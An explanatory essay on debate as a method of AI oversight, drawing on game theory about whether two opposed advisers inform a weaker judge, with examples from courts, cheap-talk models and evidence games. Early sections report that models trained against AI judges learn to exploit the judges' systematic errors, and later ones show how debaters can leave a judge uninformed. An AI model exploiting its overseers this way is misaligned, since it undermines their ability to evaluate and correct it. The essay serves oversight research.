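# Does zero-sum rivalry between two advisers make them tell the truth? Debate as an oversight method and its game-theoretic limits

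## Two advisers, one judge: the contest and what counts as success

A person who must decide a question she does not understand well can ask someone who does. If that adviser stands to gain from her answer, she has reason to doubt the advice. An old remedy is to add a second adviser who wants the opposite, and to let each attack the other's claims. Courts in common-law countries work roughly this way. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied a version called debate, in which both advisers are AI systems.

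The judge is whoever hears both advisers and decides, such as a juror, a voter, a judge in court, or a weak AI system that has to assess a stronger one. An adviser is any person or machine that knows more about the question than the judge and reports to her. The rivalry between two advisers is zero-sum when one adviser's gain is exactly the other's loss. That sum doesn't include the judge's own gains and losses, so two advisers can be perfectly opposed and still leave her misinformed.

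### Where the question comes from

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a contest finds the truth. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges refuse closing arguments in trials without a jury. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the adversary system rests on the premise that partisan advocacy on both sides is the best way to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Frankel (1975), who had been a federal trial judge for nine years, challenged that tradition in *The Search for Truth*. He wrote that the adversary system "rates truth too low" because an advocate's job is to win, and that people who look for facts in history or medicine do not copy the courtroom. He was following Jerome Frank, another judge. Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, traces Frank's attack on adversarial trials to a chapter that contrasts a "fight theory"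 of trials with a "truth theory". Frankel admitted that his factual claims rested on introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied the question to training AI systems. Developers often train a system by having people approve or disapprove of what it does. This works even for some tasks people cannot do themselves. Nobody can easily steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it managed one. The method stops working when people cannot recognise a good result either. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but the human may be unable to tell whether it is real, and then someone has to find the flaw in the criticism, and so on. OpenAI, where all three researchers worked, gave the example of a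 computer-security system whose actions a human overseer might be unable to follow.

The proposal was to have two systems argue in front of the judge and to reward the winner. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which of them won. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may have thought of neither point. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because the debates were meant to shape its opening answers.

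Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A novice shown one move by a champion program has no way to judge it. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two continue to the end, the novice only has to check who has the higher score. Most questions lack Go's fixed rules and score, so they thought the value of debate with human judges had to be tested by experiment.

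In 2018, overseers weaker than the models they judged were mostly a future concern. Developers now use AI models to score the output of other models during training, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, regard it as a natural next step for each generation of models to judge the training of the next. The model in training then learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, and this problem gets worse as the gap in ability between model and judge widens. A second model that attacks the first one's answers might make the judge harder to exploit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate as a promising way to train models, but the exploitation of judges as a problem still unsolved.

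### Payoffs, equilibrium and two kinds of message

In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers, one of them right. The winning adviser gains 1 and the losing adviser loses 1, so their payoffs always add up to zero. Real schemes often divide a fixed total instead. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge model for eight separate votes on whether an answer is correct. If six votes favour the system that gave the answer, it earns 0.75 and its critic earns 0.25. The sum is always 1, so subtracting one half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum. The two versions are strategically equivalent because subtracting the same amount in every outcome never changes which choice is better for a player.

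An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This makes it stable, but it can be good or bad for the judge. One game may have several equilibria, and the judge may learn much more in some than in others.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a small example of an equilibrium in which the speaker tells the truth. A company wants to hire Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, but the company does not. It has a demanding job, which suits high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits low ability. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the other nothing. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 and the demanding one nothing. Suppose Sally states her ability truthfully and the company believes her. Sally has no reason to change, because a lie would put her in a job worth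 nothing to her. The company has no reason to change either, because if it ignored her it would sometimes give her the wrong job. The company therefore learns everything it needs in this equilibrium.

Sally's statement was cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". It informed the company only because Sally wanted the company to be right. If one payoff changed, so that the demanding job was worth 2 to her whatever her ability, a low-ability Sally would claim to be able, and the company could no longer rely on the claim. Two opposed advisers cannot both want the judge to be right, and the judge may not know whether either of them does.

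Verifiable evidence is evidence that an adviser can withhold but cannot forge, such as a signed contract that the judge can inspect, if signatures are hard to fake. An adviser with such evidence can still mislead the judge by choosing what to show. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties who hold such evidence leads to full revelation, meaning that the judge ends up knowing everything relevant that the advisers know. Irving and colleagues saw that their own proposal needs some evidence of this kind when the question depends on facts hidden from the judge. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.

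Theorists also differ over how to treat the judge. Economists commonly make her a third player, who knows that the advisers have motives and discounts what they tell her accordingly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, instead treat her way of deciding as part of the rules, like the scoring of a board game. The debaters are then the only players, and a standard theorem about two-player zero-sum games applies, which says that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. This fixes how much each debater can expect to win, but whether the winning answer is true depends on the judge's rule.

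### Three forms of rivalry

The term "opposed experts" can refer to any of three arrangements, and results about one often do not apply to another.

When advisers are assigned sides, each gains if the judge accepts its answer, whether or not that answer is true. Lawyers are in this position. Frankel thought that truth and victory were incompatible for a considerable share of the lawyers in court at any given time. This is hard to deny when two lawyers contradict each other on a plain matter of fact.

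A friendly adviser gains when the judge is right and a hostile adviser gains when she is wrong, so their payoffs depend on the truth. The judge knows she faces one of each, but not which is which. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) set up this arrangement in the laboratory, with students as judges answering mathematics problems.

The table shows the payoffs in both arrangements for a question whose answer is either A or B. In the column for assigned sides, adviser 1 defends A and adviser 2 defends B. In the last column, adviser 1 is friendly and adviser 2 is hostile. The first number in each pair is adviser 1's payoff.

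| True answer | Judge's verdict | Assigned sides | Friendly and hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| A | B | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| B | A | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| B | B | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two arrangements have identical payoffs when A is true but not when B is true, because the lawyer for A still wants the verdict A while the friendly adviser now wants B. The judge knows before the trial what each lawyer will conclude, so she can learn only from the support he offers for that conclusion. She can't predict a hostile adviser's conclusion in the same way, because he may lie or may tell the truth in the hope that she will disbelieve it. He may even give the same answer as his friendly rival, which opposing lawyers in a contested case do not do.

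In the free-choice form, which Irving and colleagues chose deliberately, each adviser picks an answer to defend and is rewarded for winning. Both may defend the same answer. The reward depends only on winning, not on whether the judge is informed or fooled, so an adviser who wins with a falsehood gets as much as one who wins with the truth. The method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an adviser who wants to win should choose a true answer. They present the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

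Actual schemes mix the forms. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, one copy of a model chooses its own answer to a mathematics problem, and another copy criticises it. They describe this as debate without assigned sides, and in one version they instruct the critic to confirm correct solutions. Yet the critic's reward rises only as the judge's votes go against the answer, so its incentives do give it a side. When the answer is correct, the critic gains by misleading the judge.

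Experimenters also use debates with assigned sides to learn about debates in which the debaters choose their own. Irving and colleagues tested debate on a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The two debaters saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in all. The experimenters assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, and the liar had to commit to a false digit before play began. They reasoned that if honesty beats every available lie, a debater free to choose would choose honesty. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. On the other 11.1%, by the same reasoning, a debater who cared only about winning would have done better to lie.

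### Three meanings of success

Saying that rivalry "works" can mean that the advisers' statements are true, that the judge's verdict is right, or that she decides better than she would have alone. Boudreau and McCubbins measured the truth of the advisers' statements separately from the improvement in their listeners' decisions. In one part of their study, the advisers always contradicted each other, but their listeners still did better than people who had no advice.

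Frankel's example of a flat contradiction is whether a driver passed a red light. Suppose a judge decides 100 such cases, and gets 60 right when she reads only the police report. Then two lawyers join each case, one arguing that the light was red and the other that it was not. One of them is always wrong, so 100 of the 200 conclusions she hears are false. But the lawyer with the true case can often find evidence his opponent cannot match, such as a second witness or film from a passing bus. Suppose this evidence corrects 20 of the 40 cases she would have got wrong, while clever argument misleads her in 5 of the 60 she would have got right. She now decides 75 cases correctly, so the lawyers have left her much better informed even though half their conclusions were false.

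Conversely, two advisers may both tell the truth without helping the judge, because she has no way of knowing that they are truthful and so ignores them.

Even the truth of statements has to be assessed with care. In the digit experiment, the game allowed only genuine pixels, so the liar's only false statement was the digit named. The liar misled by choosing which genuine pixels to show. The result also illustrates the other two measures. One of the two named digits was false in every game, yet the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, from 59.4% with six randomly chosen pixels.

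Kovařík and Carey define the second meaning of success, a right verdict, precisely. They give every possible answer a number, zero or higher, that measures how far it is from the truth. For a yes-or-no question, the right answer gets 0 and the wrong one gets 1. For the choice of a restaurant, the number could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. The debate error is the number given to the winning answer. They call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to zero error, whatever the facts are. A weaker version requires only that the error be small on average, so a debate that meets it may still fail every time on one particular kind of question. The measure depends only on the final answer. Kenton and colleagues similarly instruct their judge to rule on whether the final answer is correct and not on the reasoning behind it, so a right answer with a bad argument counts as a success.

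For the third meaning, the result depends on what the contest is compared with. Boudreau and McCubbins compare their listeners with people who had no advice. Researchers who study debate between AI systems often prefer a harder comparison called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues one side to the judge. If a judge does better with two rivals than with no advice, most of the gain may come from hearing an informed adviser, with little added by the rivalry.

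The form of the rivalry limits what kind of success is possible. When two lawyers must defend contradictory answers, no incentive could make both conclusions true, so it would be odd to count that against the contest. When debaters can choose their answers, both can argue for the truth, and Irving and colleagues hoped for an equilibrium in which both try to do so as convincingly as they can. A contest between a friendly and a hostile adviser falls between these cases, because both are free to speak truthfully but the hostile one gains only if the judge gets the answer wrong.

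## When lies are free: why opposed advisers can leave the judge no wiser

The company could believe Sally because she wanted it to give her the right job. Most advisers' goals differ a little from those of the person they advise. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much such an adviser can convey when lying carries no penalty. In their model, one adviser knows a number, the judge acts after hearing him, and both care about what she does. They proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem stands.

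Suppose the right budget for a project could be anything from 0 to 100, with every figure equally likely, and the adviser always wants 10 more than the right figure. If the judge believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. But he can credibly say "low" when the right figure is under 30 and "high" when it is over 30. The judge then spends 15 on hearing "low" and 65 on hearing "high", the middle of each range. If the right figure is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is 25 away from either budget, so he does not care which she picks. Below 30 he prefers 15, and above it he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie about the range. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one it wants, no equilibrium in this example conveys more than two ranges. If the adviser wanted 25 or more above the right figure, no equilibrium would convey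 anything.

Every game of this kind also has an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the judge learns nothing. The judge ignores the adviser, so the adviser has no reason to make his words depend on the facts. A single adviser with a small bias also allows equilibria in which the judge learns something, but when advisers are opposed, babbling can be the only equilibrium.

### Believing one stranger

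Many questions have only two possible answers. In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modelled a voter who must choose between two options, x and y, after hearing a speaker she may not know. Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out the model and its proofs. The voter starts with three probabilities: that x is better for her than y (b), that the speaker shares her interests (c), and that he knows which option is better (k). The speaker tells her that x is "better" or "worse", and he can lie.

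The model has only one kind of equilibrium apart from babbling and codes in which "better" means worse. In it, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if he shares the voter's interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers, and the voter believes what she hears. This equilibrium exists only if the voter thinks the speaker is probably on her side (c > 1/2) and might know something (k > 0).

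Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If a speaker certainly knows the answer, his statement is true with probability c. Suppose c is 0.7 and the voter was already 80% sure that x was better. After hearing "worse", she is still about 63% sure, so she chooses x anyway. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her, c has to exceed her initial confidence before his statement can change her choice.

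### Adding a rival

Now suppose there are two advisers, one friendly and one hostile, with the roles assigned by a fair coin toss. Both advisers know the result of the toss, but the judge does not. The state of the world is either a or b, and both advisers know the state. They report at the same time and may say whatever they like.

Suppose first that the friendly adviser tells the truth and the hostile one lies. The table gives the reports, adviser 1's first.

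| True state | Adviser 1 is friendly | Adviser 2 is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| a | "a", "b" | "b", "a" |
| b | "b", "a" | "a", "b" |

The two columns are equally likely. In either state, the judge hears "a, b" half the time and "b, a" the other half, so neither pair is evidence about the state.

The friendly adviser might try something cleverer. He could use a code, or randomise, or give a long speech. None of this helps him, as long as the judge cannot check the speech, because the hostile adviser can always say what the friendly one would have said in the other state. Let Fₐ(m) be the probability that the friendly adviser sends message m when the state is a, and F_b(m) the probability that he sends it when the state is b. The hostile adviser reverses this: in state a he picks his message with the probabilities F_b, and in state b with the probabilities Fₐ. The chance that the judge receives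 m from adviser 1 and n from adviser 2 is then

- in state a: ½ Fₐ(m) F_b(n) + ½ F_b(m) Fₐ(n)
- in state b: ½ F_b(m) Fₐ(n) + ½ Fₐ(m) F_b(n)

These are the same two terms in a different order. Every pair of messages is equally likely in states a and b, so hearing them doesn't change the judge's beliefs. If a friendly adviser would speak differently in seat 1 than in seat 2, the hostile one imitates how a friendly adviser would speak in his seat, and the sums still match.

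Because the hostile adviser can wipe out the information, no equilibrium lets the judge decide better than she would alone. Suppose that in some equilibrium she decided better than she would on her prior beliefs. A hostile adviser could bring her back down to that level by switching to mirroring. He gains when she is wrong, so he would switch, and this could not have been an equilibrium. (There are two possible hostile advisers, one for each seat, but only one is present in any given case. If mirroring by both would hurt the judge, mirroring by at least one must hurt her when he is present.) She is much worse off than Crawford and Sobel's judge, who may learn something useful from one mildly biased adviser.

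In Boudreau and McCubbins's analysis, the judge can't count on the advisers' agreement to reveal the truth. If the friendly adviser always told the truth, two reports of "a" would prove that the state was a, so a hostile adviser who knew this would never agree with him, and the judge would hear only contradictions. They predicted that the people in their experiment who heard two such advisers would do no better than people who heard nobody. They made no prediction about how often the advisers would tell the truth, since an adviser whom everyone ignores can say anything. The subjects did better than predicted. Minozzi and Woon (2016) also found that equilibrium predictions fared poorly in another experiment with two advisers, reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, but there the advisers exaggerated more and more and communication broke down over time.

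### If the judge knows a little about who is who

The derivation depends on the coin being fair. Suppose instead that the judge knows adviser 1 is friendly, and adviser 2 hostile, with probability 0.7, and that both states are equally likely beforehand. If the friendly adviser tells the truth and the hostile one lies, the judge hears "a, b" 70% of the time in state a and 30% of the time in state b. After "a, b" she should put 70% on a. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that she should believe adviser 1 and ignore adviser 2. This is an equilibrium, because adviser 1 wants to tell the truth if he is friendly and lie if he is hostile, and nothing adviser 2 says makes any difference.

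She is now right 70% of the time, the same as she would be with adviser 1 alone. No other way of using the pair can do better, because mirroring still caps her accuracy at 70%. The gain comes from what she knows about the advisers, and the contest between them adds nothing. A second adviser is useful only if she has reason to distrust adviser 1. If adviser 1 is friendly with probability 0.3, she can learn nothing from him alone, but she can listen to his rival, who is friendly with probability 0.7.

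### Assigned sides

A judge knows which verdict each lawyer wants, but that does not make their bare assertions more useful. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) gives the argument in the case of a single adviser who wants the same action from the judge whatever the facts are. If one message got her to do more of what he wants than she would have done without advice, he would send it whatever the facts were. She would then learn nothing from it, so it could not have changed what she did.

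Adviser 1 wants the verdict a and adviser 2 wants the verdict b. For any fixed rule the judge uses to decide, what the advisers can say, how she responds and what they gain are the same whether the truth is a or b. They are therefore playing the same zero-sum game whichever is true. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff, so adviser 1 must win equally often either way. If he wins 60% of the time, the judge says "a" in 60% of the cases where a is true and in 60% of the cases where it is false. She could do as well by ignoring both advisers and choosing the answer that seemed likelier at the start.

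The free-choice form is less clear-cut. Suppose both debaters name the true answer, and the judge accepts any answer they agree on. She picks the winner by coin toss whether or not they agree. Each debater then wins half the time whatever it says, so truth-telling is an equilibrium, but lying carries no penalty. This equilibrium is also fragile. If the judge instead settles disagreements in favour of the answer that sounded more plausible beforehand, each debater does best to name that answer, true or not, and she again learns nothing.

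### The same result for language models

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, proved a parallel proposition about competitive debate between language models. On a yes-or-no question, model A argues for yes and model B for no, and each one's payoff is the probability that the judge takes its side. The judge starts with both models' initial answers and reasoning, and an ideal judge using only that material would err at some rate, R₀. Chen and colleagues assume that she weighs the debate messages correctly by the rules of probability and that each message can shift her by only a limited amount. If she uses the best possible decision rule and the debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her, her error rate is R₀, the same as without a debate.

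The proof has two parts. First, the judge can ignore the transcript, so the debate need not raise her error rate above R₀. Second, the debate isn't guaranteed to lower her error rate below R₀, because the debaters can make the transcript worthless. Their payoffs depend only on the verdict, so they can have a babbling equilibrium, like the one with a single speaker, in which their messages follow the same pattern whether the true answer is yes or no.

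Chen and colleagues describe the proposition as a worst-case statement that competition alone does not guarantee an improvement. They accept that debate has helped the judge in some experiments, and suggest that those debaters reached a better equilibrium. If debaters with assigned sides can only assert things, that can't be the explanation, because the argument about the two lawyers covers every equilibrium, not only the worst one. It seems more likely that the judges in those experiments could check something, or that the debaters did not play as well as they could have.

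The model assumes that the judge cannot check what the debaters tell her. A debater can send any message in either state, and the message has the same effect on the judge whether or not it is true. In practice, an AI debater may quote a document that the judge can open or show a calculation that she can redo. A false quotation then helps the debater less than a true one. The proposition does not apply to debates of this kind.

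It also gives little reason to think that cooperation would do better. Chen and colleagues define a collaborative debate, in which each model's payoff is the amount of information its message carries about the right answer, and they prove that the judge's error rate is no higher than R₀ and may be lower. But they compare the best equilibrium of the collaborative version with the worst equilibrium of the competitive one. An overseer who does not know the right answer would also find it hard to reward the models according to how much their messages reveal about it. In practice, Chen and colleagues prompt the models to collaborate and add a program that checks quotations for an exact match, which is a departure from cheap talk. In their tests on error detection, competitive debate did worse than the better of the two models working alone. The judge in those tests was therefore not ideal, since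 an ideal judge could have avoided such a loss by ignoring the debate.

### How biased experts can still inform

Economists have found several ways to get information from rival experts who face no penalty for lying. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, note that the gain from a second expert in these models depends on what the experts want, how many dimensions the question has, and when they report. Of these, what the experts want matters most for the comparison with zero-sum rivalry.

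An adviser who wants the budget to be 10 above the right figure still cares what that figure is. He would rather the judge got it exactly right than overshot by 50, so his preferences depend on the state. He also shares a dislike of very large errors with the judge, and even with a rival who wants 10 too little. The judge can use this shared dislike to learn the exact figure. She asks each adviser for it in private and adopts their answer if they agree. If the adviser who wants more names a higher figure than the adviser who wants less, she sets the budget at 0 or 100, whichever would be bad for both. Neither adviser then gains by misreporting.

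The 1999 version of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives the exact condition for two opposed advisers on a one-dimensional question. An equilibrium with full revelation exists if the sum of the two biases is no larger than half the range of possible states. In the budget example, the biases add up to 20 and half the range is 50, so the condition holds. But in a strictly zero-sum contest, any verdict that hurts one adviser helps the other, so the judge has no threat like the ruinous budget that works on both.

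Battaglini himself found these equilibria implausible. When the advisers contradict each other, the judge has to believe, without good reason, in an extreme state of affairs that neither reported. He tested the equilibria by giving each adviser a tiny chance of being mistaken about the facts, so that even honest advisers sometimes disagree. Equilibria in which both advisers report the truth then disappear, however small their biases. If both biases are large, every other equilibrium with full revelation disappears too.

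In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) had two experts speak in turn and found that no equilibrium of that game reveals everything. Consulting both experts is always better for the judge than consulting one if they lean in opposite directions, and never better if they lean the same way. If the debate is extended to allow rebuttal, opposed experts may reveal everything. This is probably the most encouraging result for rivalry in the cheap-talk literature, and the rebuttal stage makes the game resemble a debate. But these experts are opposed only in that one wants somewhat more than the judge and the other somewhat less. Both would suffer from an extreme decision, so the result does not carry over to advisers who care only about winning.

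In Battaglini's account of earlier work by Krishna and Morgan, a judge can learn everything from two experts who lean the same way, provided they report at the same time. If both want to spend too much, she takes the lower of their two figures. Neither can raise the budget by exaggerating alone, and neither wants to lower it. But they can mislead her by agreeing beforehand to exaggerate together, and the equilibrium also fails if the experts sometimes make mistakes.

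Battaglini's main result is about questions with more than one dimension. His example is the 1977 U.S. House debate over the Clean Air Act, in which the two lobbies were biased about different things. Environmentalists talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and the car industry about jobs.

To see how a judge can exploit this, suppose a city must decide how much to spend on buses and parks. The right amounts are 60 for buses and 40 for parks. Adviser 1 agrees with the city about buses but wants to spend 20 too much on parks. Adviser 2 agrees about parks but wants to spend 20 too much on buses. The city asks both advisers about both amounts, but believes adviser 1 only about buses and adviser 2 only about parks. If adviser 1 claims that buses need 70, the city spends 70 on buses and still spends 40 on parks. He wanted 60 on each, so the lie moves bus spending away from what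 he wants without raising parks spending. He therefore does best to tell the truth about buses, and the same reasoning applies to adviser 2 on parks.

Real biases rarely match individual budget items this neatly, but the method doesn't require them to. Adviser 1 might want 20 too much for parks and 10 too much for buses. There is still a way to trade buses against parks so that any move away from the city's ideal, in either direction, makes him worse off. The city can rely on him about that combination and on adviser 2 about another. As long as the two combinations differ, together they determine both amounts.

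In the published version, Battaglini (2002) states that full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. Unlike the one-dimensional schemes, this one also works when the experts make small mistakes. Any two reports together describe a possible state, so the judge never has to explain a contradiction between them. If losses grow with the square of the error, the experts also cannot gain by colluding.

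The method requires the advisers' biases to point along different lines. Suppose one adviser wants more for parks than the city does, the other wants less, and both agree with the city about buses. The city can then trust either adviser about buses but neither about parks. Battaglini's construction fails in this case because the advisers' preferred outcomes lie on a single line through the judge's own. The judge must also know the direction of each adviser's bias, and this condition is not met when one adviser is friendly, the other is hostile, and the judge doesn't know which is which.

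## When evidence cannot be forged: why opposed advisers reveal what they know

A judge can assess advisers' unverifiable claims only by considering their motives. When the advisers hold verifiable evidence, she can also learn from what they show and what they withhold.

### What a single adviser gives away

Under favourable conditions, a decision-maker doesn't even need a second adviser. Suppose a job applicant holds a certificate with a score from 1 to 5, and the employer pays a wage equal to the score she expects him to have. An applicant with a 5 shows his certificate, because otherwise she would group him with weaker applicants. Silence then means a 4 at most, so an applicant with a 4 shows his too, and the same reasoning applies down to the 2s. An applicant with a 1 gains nothing by showing his score, but the employer can infer it from his silence. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*,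 traces this process, which economists call unraveling, to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. It depends on the employer being sceptical, which means she assumes the worst about whatever the applicant leaves unproved.

Lipman also shows how easily this process fails. Suppose the wage is fixed and the employer would be willing to hire an average applicant. In one equilibrium, nobody shows a certificate and she hires everyone. A top scorer gains nothing by showing his, because he would be hired at the same wage anyway. If some applicants have no certificate, low scorers can hide theirs and pretend to have none. Some evidence proves only a minimum. A man who shows $10 proves that he has at least $10, but he cannot prove that he isn't hiding more. The employer must also know what the applicant wants, since otherwise she cannot tell which assumption is worst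 for him.

### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts asked whether competition could make up for a judge who lacks this scepticism. They found that a strategically sophisticated judge may not need competition if she knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can substitute for her sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

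Suppose a builder and his client dispute a bill. The invoices come to $90,000 and the client has already paid $30,000, so he owes $60,000. Both sides have copies of all the papers. The judge is naive and awards whatever the papers on her desk add up to. If the builder shows only the invoices, the client produces his receipts to stop her from awarding $90,000. Any award other than $60,000 hurts one of the two, and whoever it hurts can show her the complete file, so she never has to ask why someone kept a paper back. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state more generally that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the facts are, some adviser wants the judge to know them.

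This argument works only if both sides have the complete file. If the builder alone had a record of the payments, the naive judge would award $90,000.

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) drops the assumption that advisers can prove everything they know. It finds that a judge who knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences needs surprisingly little proof to reach the right conclusion, because one of the speakers will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

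Lipman illustrates this with two lawyers who argue about damages. The first wants a large award and has no evidence. The second wants a small award and can disprove any one incorrect figure he chooses. The first lawyer names a figure. If the second refutes it, he names his own figure and the judge adopts that. Otherwise, she adopts the first lawyer's figure. Suppose the true damages are 60. If the first lawyer claims 90, the second proves that 90 is wrong and names 0. The first lawyer therefore claims 60, which his opponent cannot refute, and the judge awards the correct amount without knowing which lawyer wants what or which figures are possible.

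The scheme works only if the lawyers speak in turn. If they spoke at the same time, the second would have to choose a figure to rule out without knowing what the first would claim, and Lipman notes that full revelation is then impossible. The second lawyer must also be able to refute any false figure. If he couldn't refute one of them, the first lawyer would claim it whenever it was higher than the truth.

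### When an adviser may have nothing to show

A party that stays silent may be hiding something or may have no evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, allowed for this when he compared two ways to settle a dispute. In the adversarial procedure, two opposed parties present their cases to an arbitrator, while in the inquisitorial procedure she investigates for herself. Shin proved that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. It is better because she can place the burden of proof on one of them.

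In a simplified example, the claimant is right in 50 of 100 disputes and the defendant in the other 50. The claimant has conclusive proof of who is right in 90% of cases and the defendant in 30%, and each shows it only when it favours him.

| Who is right | Cases | Proved by the party who is right | Both silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Defendant | 50 | 15 | 35 |

When both are silent, the arbitrator should rule for the defendant, because a claimant with a good case would usually have proved it. With this rule, she makes 5 mistakes. If she instead investigates for herself and finds proof in 60 of 100 cases, the average of the two parties' rates, she has to guess in the other 40 and gets 20 wrong.

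The gain comes entirely from the difference between the parties. If each held proof in 60% of cases, the arbitrator would learn nothing from silence and would make 20 mistakes under either procedure. Moving knowledge from the defendant to the claimant cuts her mistakes to 5. A 1996 version of Shin's paper attributes the advantage to this kind of increasing return, in which each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last. The arbitrator can use this advantage only if she knows which party is more likely to have proof. The comparison also seems to favor the adversarial side somewhat, since in Gentzkow and Kamenica's description of the model the two advocates get two independent draws of evidence between them and the neutral investigator gets only one.

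### When advisers choose what to investigate

The strongest result in favour of zero-sum rivalry concerns advisers who gather evidence. In Ravindran and Cui (2022), *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, each adviser commissions a test, and the judge sees both its design and its result, so neither adviser can hide an unfavourable result. The advisers choose their tests at the same time, and, given the truth, the result of one test does not affect the result of the other. Each adviser may choose any test, from a useless one to one that settles the question.

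Their leading example has a prosecutor and a judge who convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.6. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the defence wants as few as possible. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since 0.3 is below her threshold.

A prosecutor with no opponent would choose a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 20 of the 70 innocent ones, because a perfect test would get him only 30 convictions. Of the 50 people flagged, exactly 60% are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She sends 20 innocent people to prison even though she knows how the test works and draws the right conclusion from it.

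The defence can also choose a test, and it picks one that clears every innocent defendant and 29 of the 30 guilty ones. Of the people the prosecutor's test flagged, the defence's test clears 20 innocent and 29 guilty defendants. The probability of guilt in this group is 29/49, or about 0.59, which is too low to convict, so the judge acquits all 49 and convicts only the guilty defendant whom the defence's test did not clear. The prosecutor can respond well to this test by flagging all the guilty and only 19 of the innocent, and the judge will then convict 49 people.

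Ravindran and Cui prove that this exchange of replies can settle only where the judge learns the truth. Here is the argument for the courtroom example:

1. The prosecutor can always commission a perfect test, which yields 30 convictions whatever the defence does. In equilibrium he must therefore get at least 30 on average, since otherwise he would switch.
2. The defence can guarantee 70 acquittals in the same way.
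3. There are only 100 verdicts to divide, so in every equilibrium the prosecutor gets exactly 30 convictions and the defence exactly 70 acquittals.
4. Suppose the defence's test left some people in doubt, meaning that an innocent and a guilty defendant could get the same result. The prosecutor could then commission a test that flags every guilty defendant and a tiny share of the innocent ones. If the share is small enough, the judge convicts anyone it flags unless the defence has proved him innocent. She convicts all 30 guilty defendants and a few innocent ones whom the defence left in doubt. That is more than 30, which step 3 rules out.
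5. Suppose instead that the prosecutor's test left people in doubt. The defence could clear every innocent defendant and a tiny share of the guilty, and get more than 70 acquittals.

Both sides therefore commission perfect tests, and the judge convicts the guilty and nobody else. Step 3 alone does not prove this, because the 30 people convicted could include some who are innocent.

This argument assumes a judge who weighs every result correctly, unlike the naive judge in the dispute about the builder's bill. But the advisers don't need to be informed at the start. Ravindran and Cui show that the conclusion usually still holds if the advisers have some private information, as long as it doesn't make them certain. Economists have since tested the prediction in the laboratory.

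### The exact condition

The general theorem depends on how each adviser's payoff varies with the judge's belief. Let p be the probability she puts on guilt after seeing both tests, and let a conviction be worth 1 to the prosecutor. Revealing the truth from that point on would give him p on average. His advantage over full revelation is therefore

- 1 − p, if p is at least 0.6, because he gets a certain conviction
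- −p, if p is below 0.6, because he gets a certain acquittal

The defence's advantage is the negative of the prosecutor's. At a belief of 0.7, for instance, the prosecutor is 0.3 better off than if the truth came out, and the defence is 0.3 worse off. The defence then wants the truth to come out and is able to reveal it.

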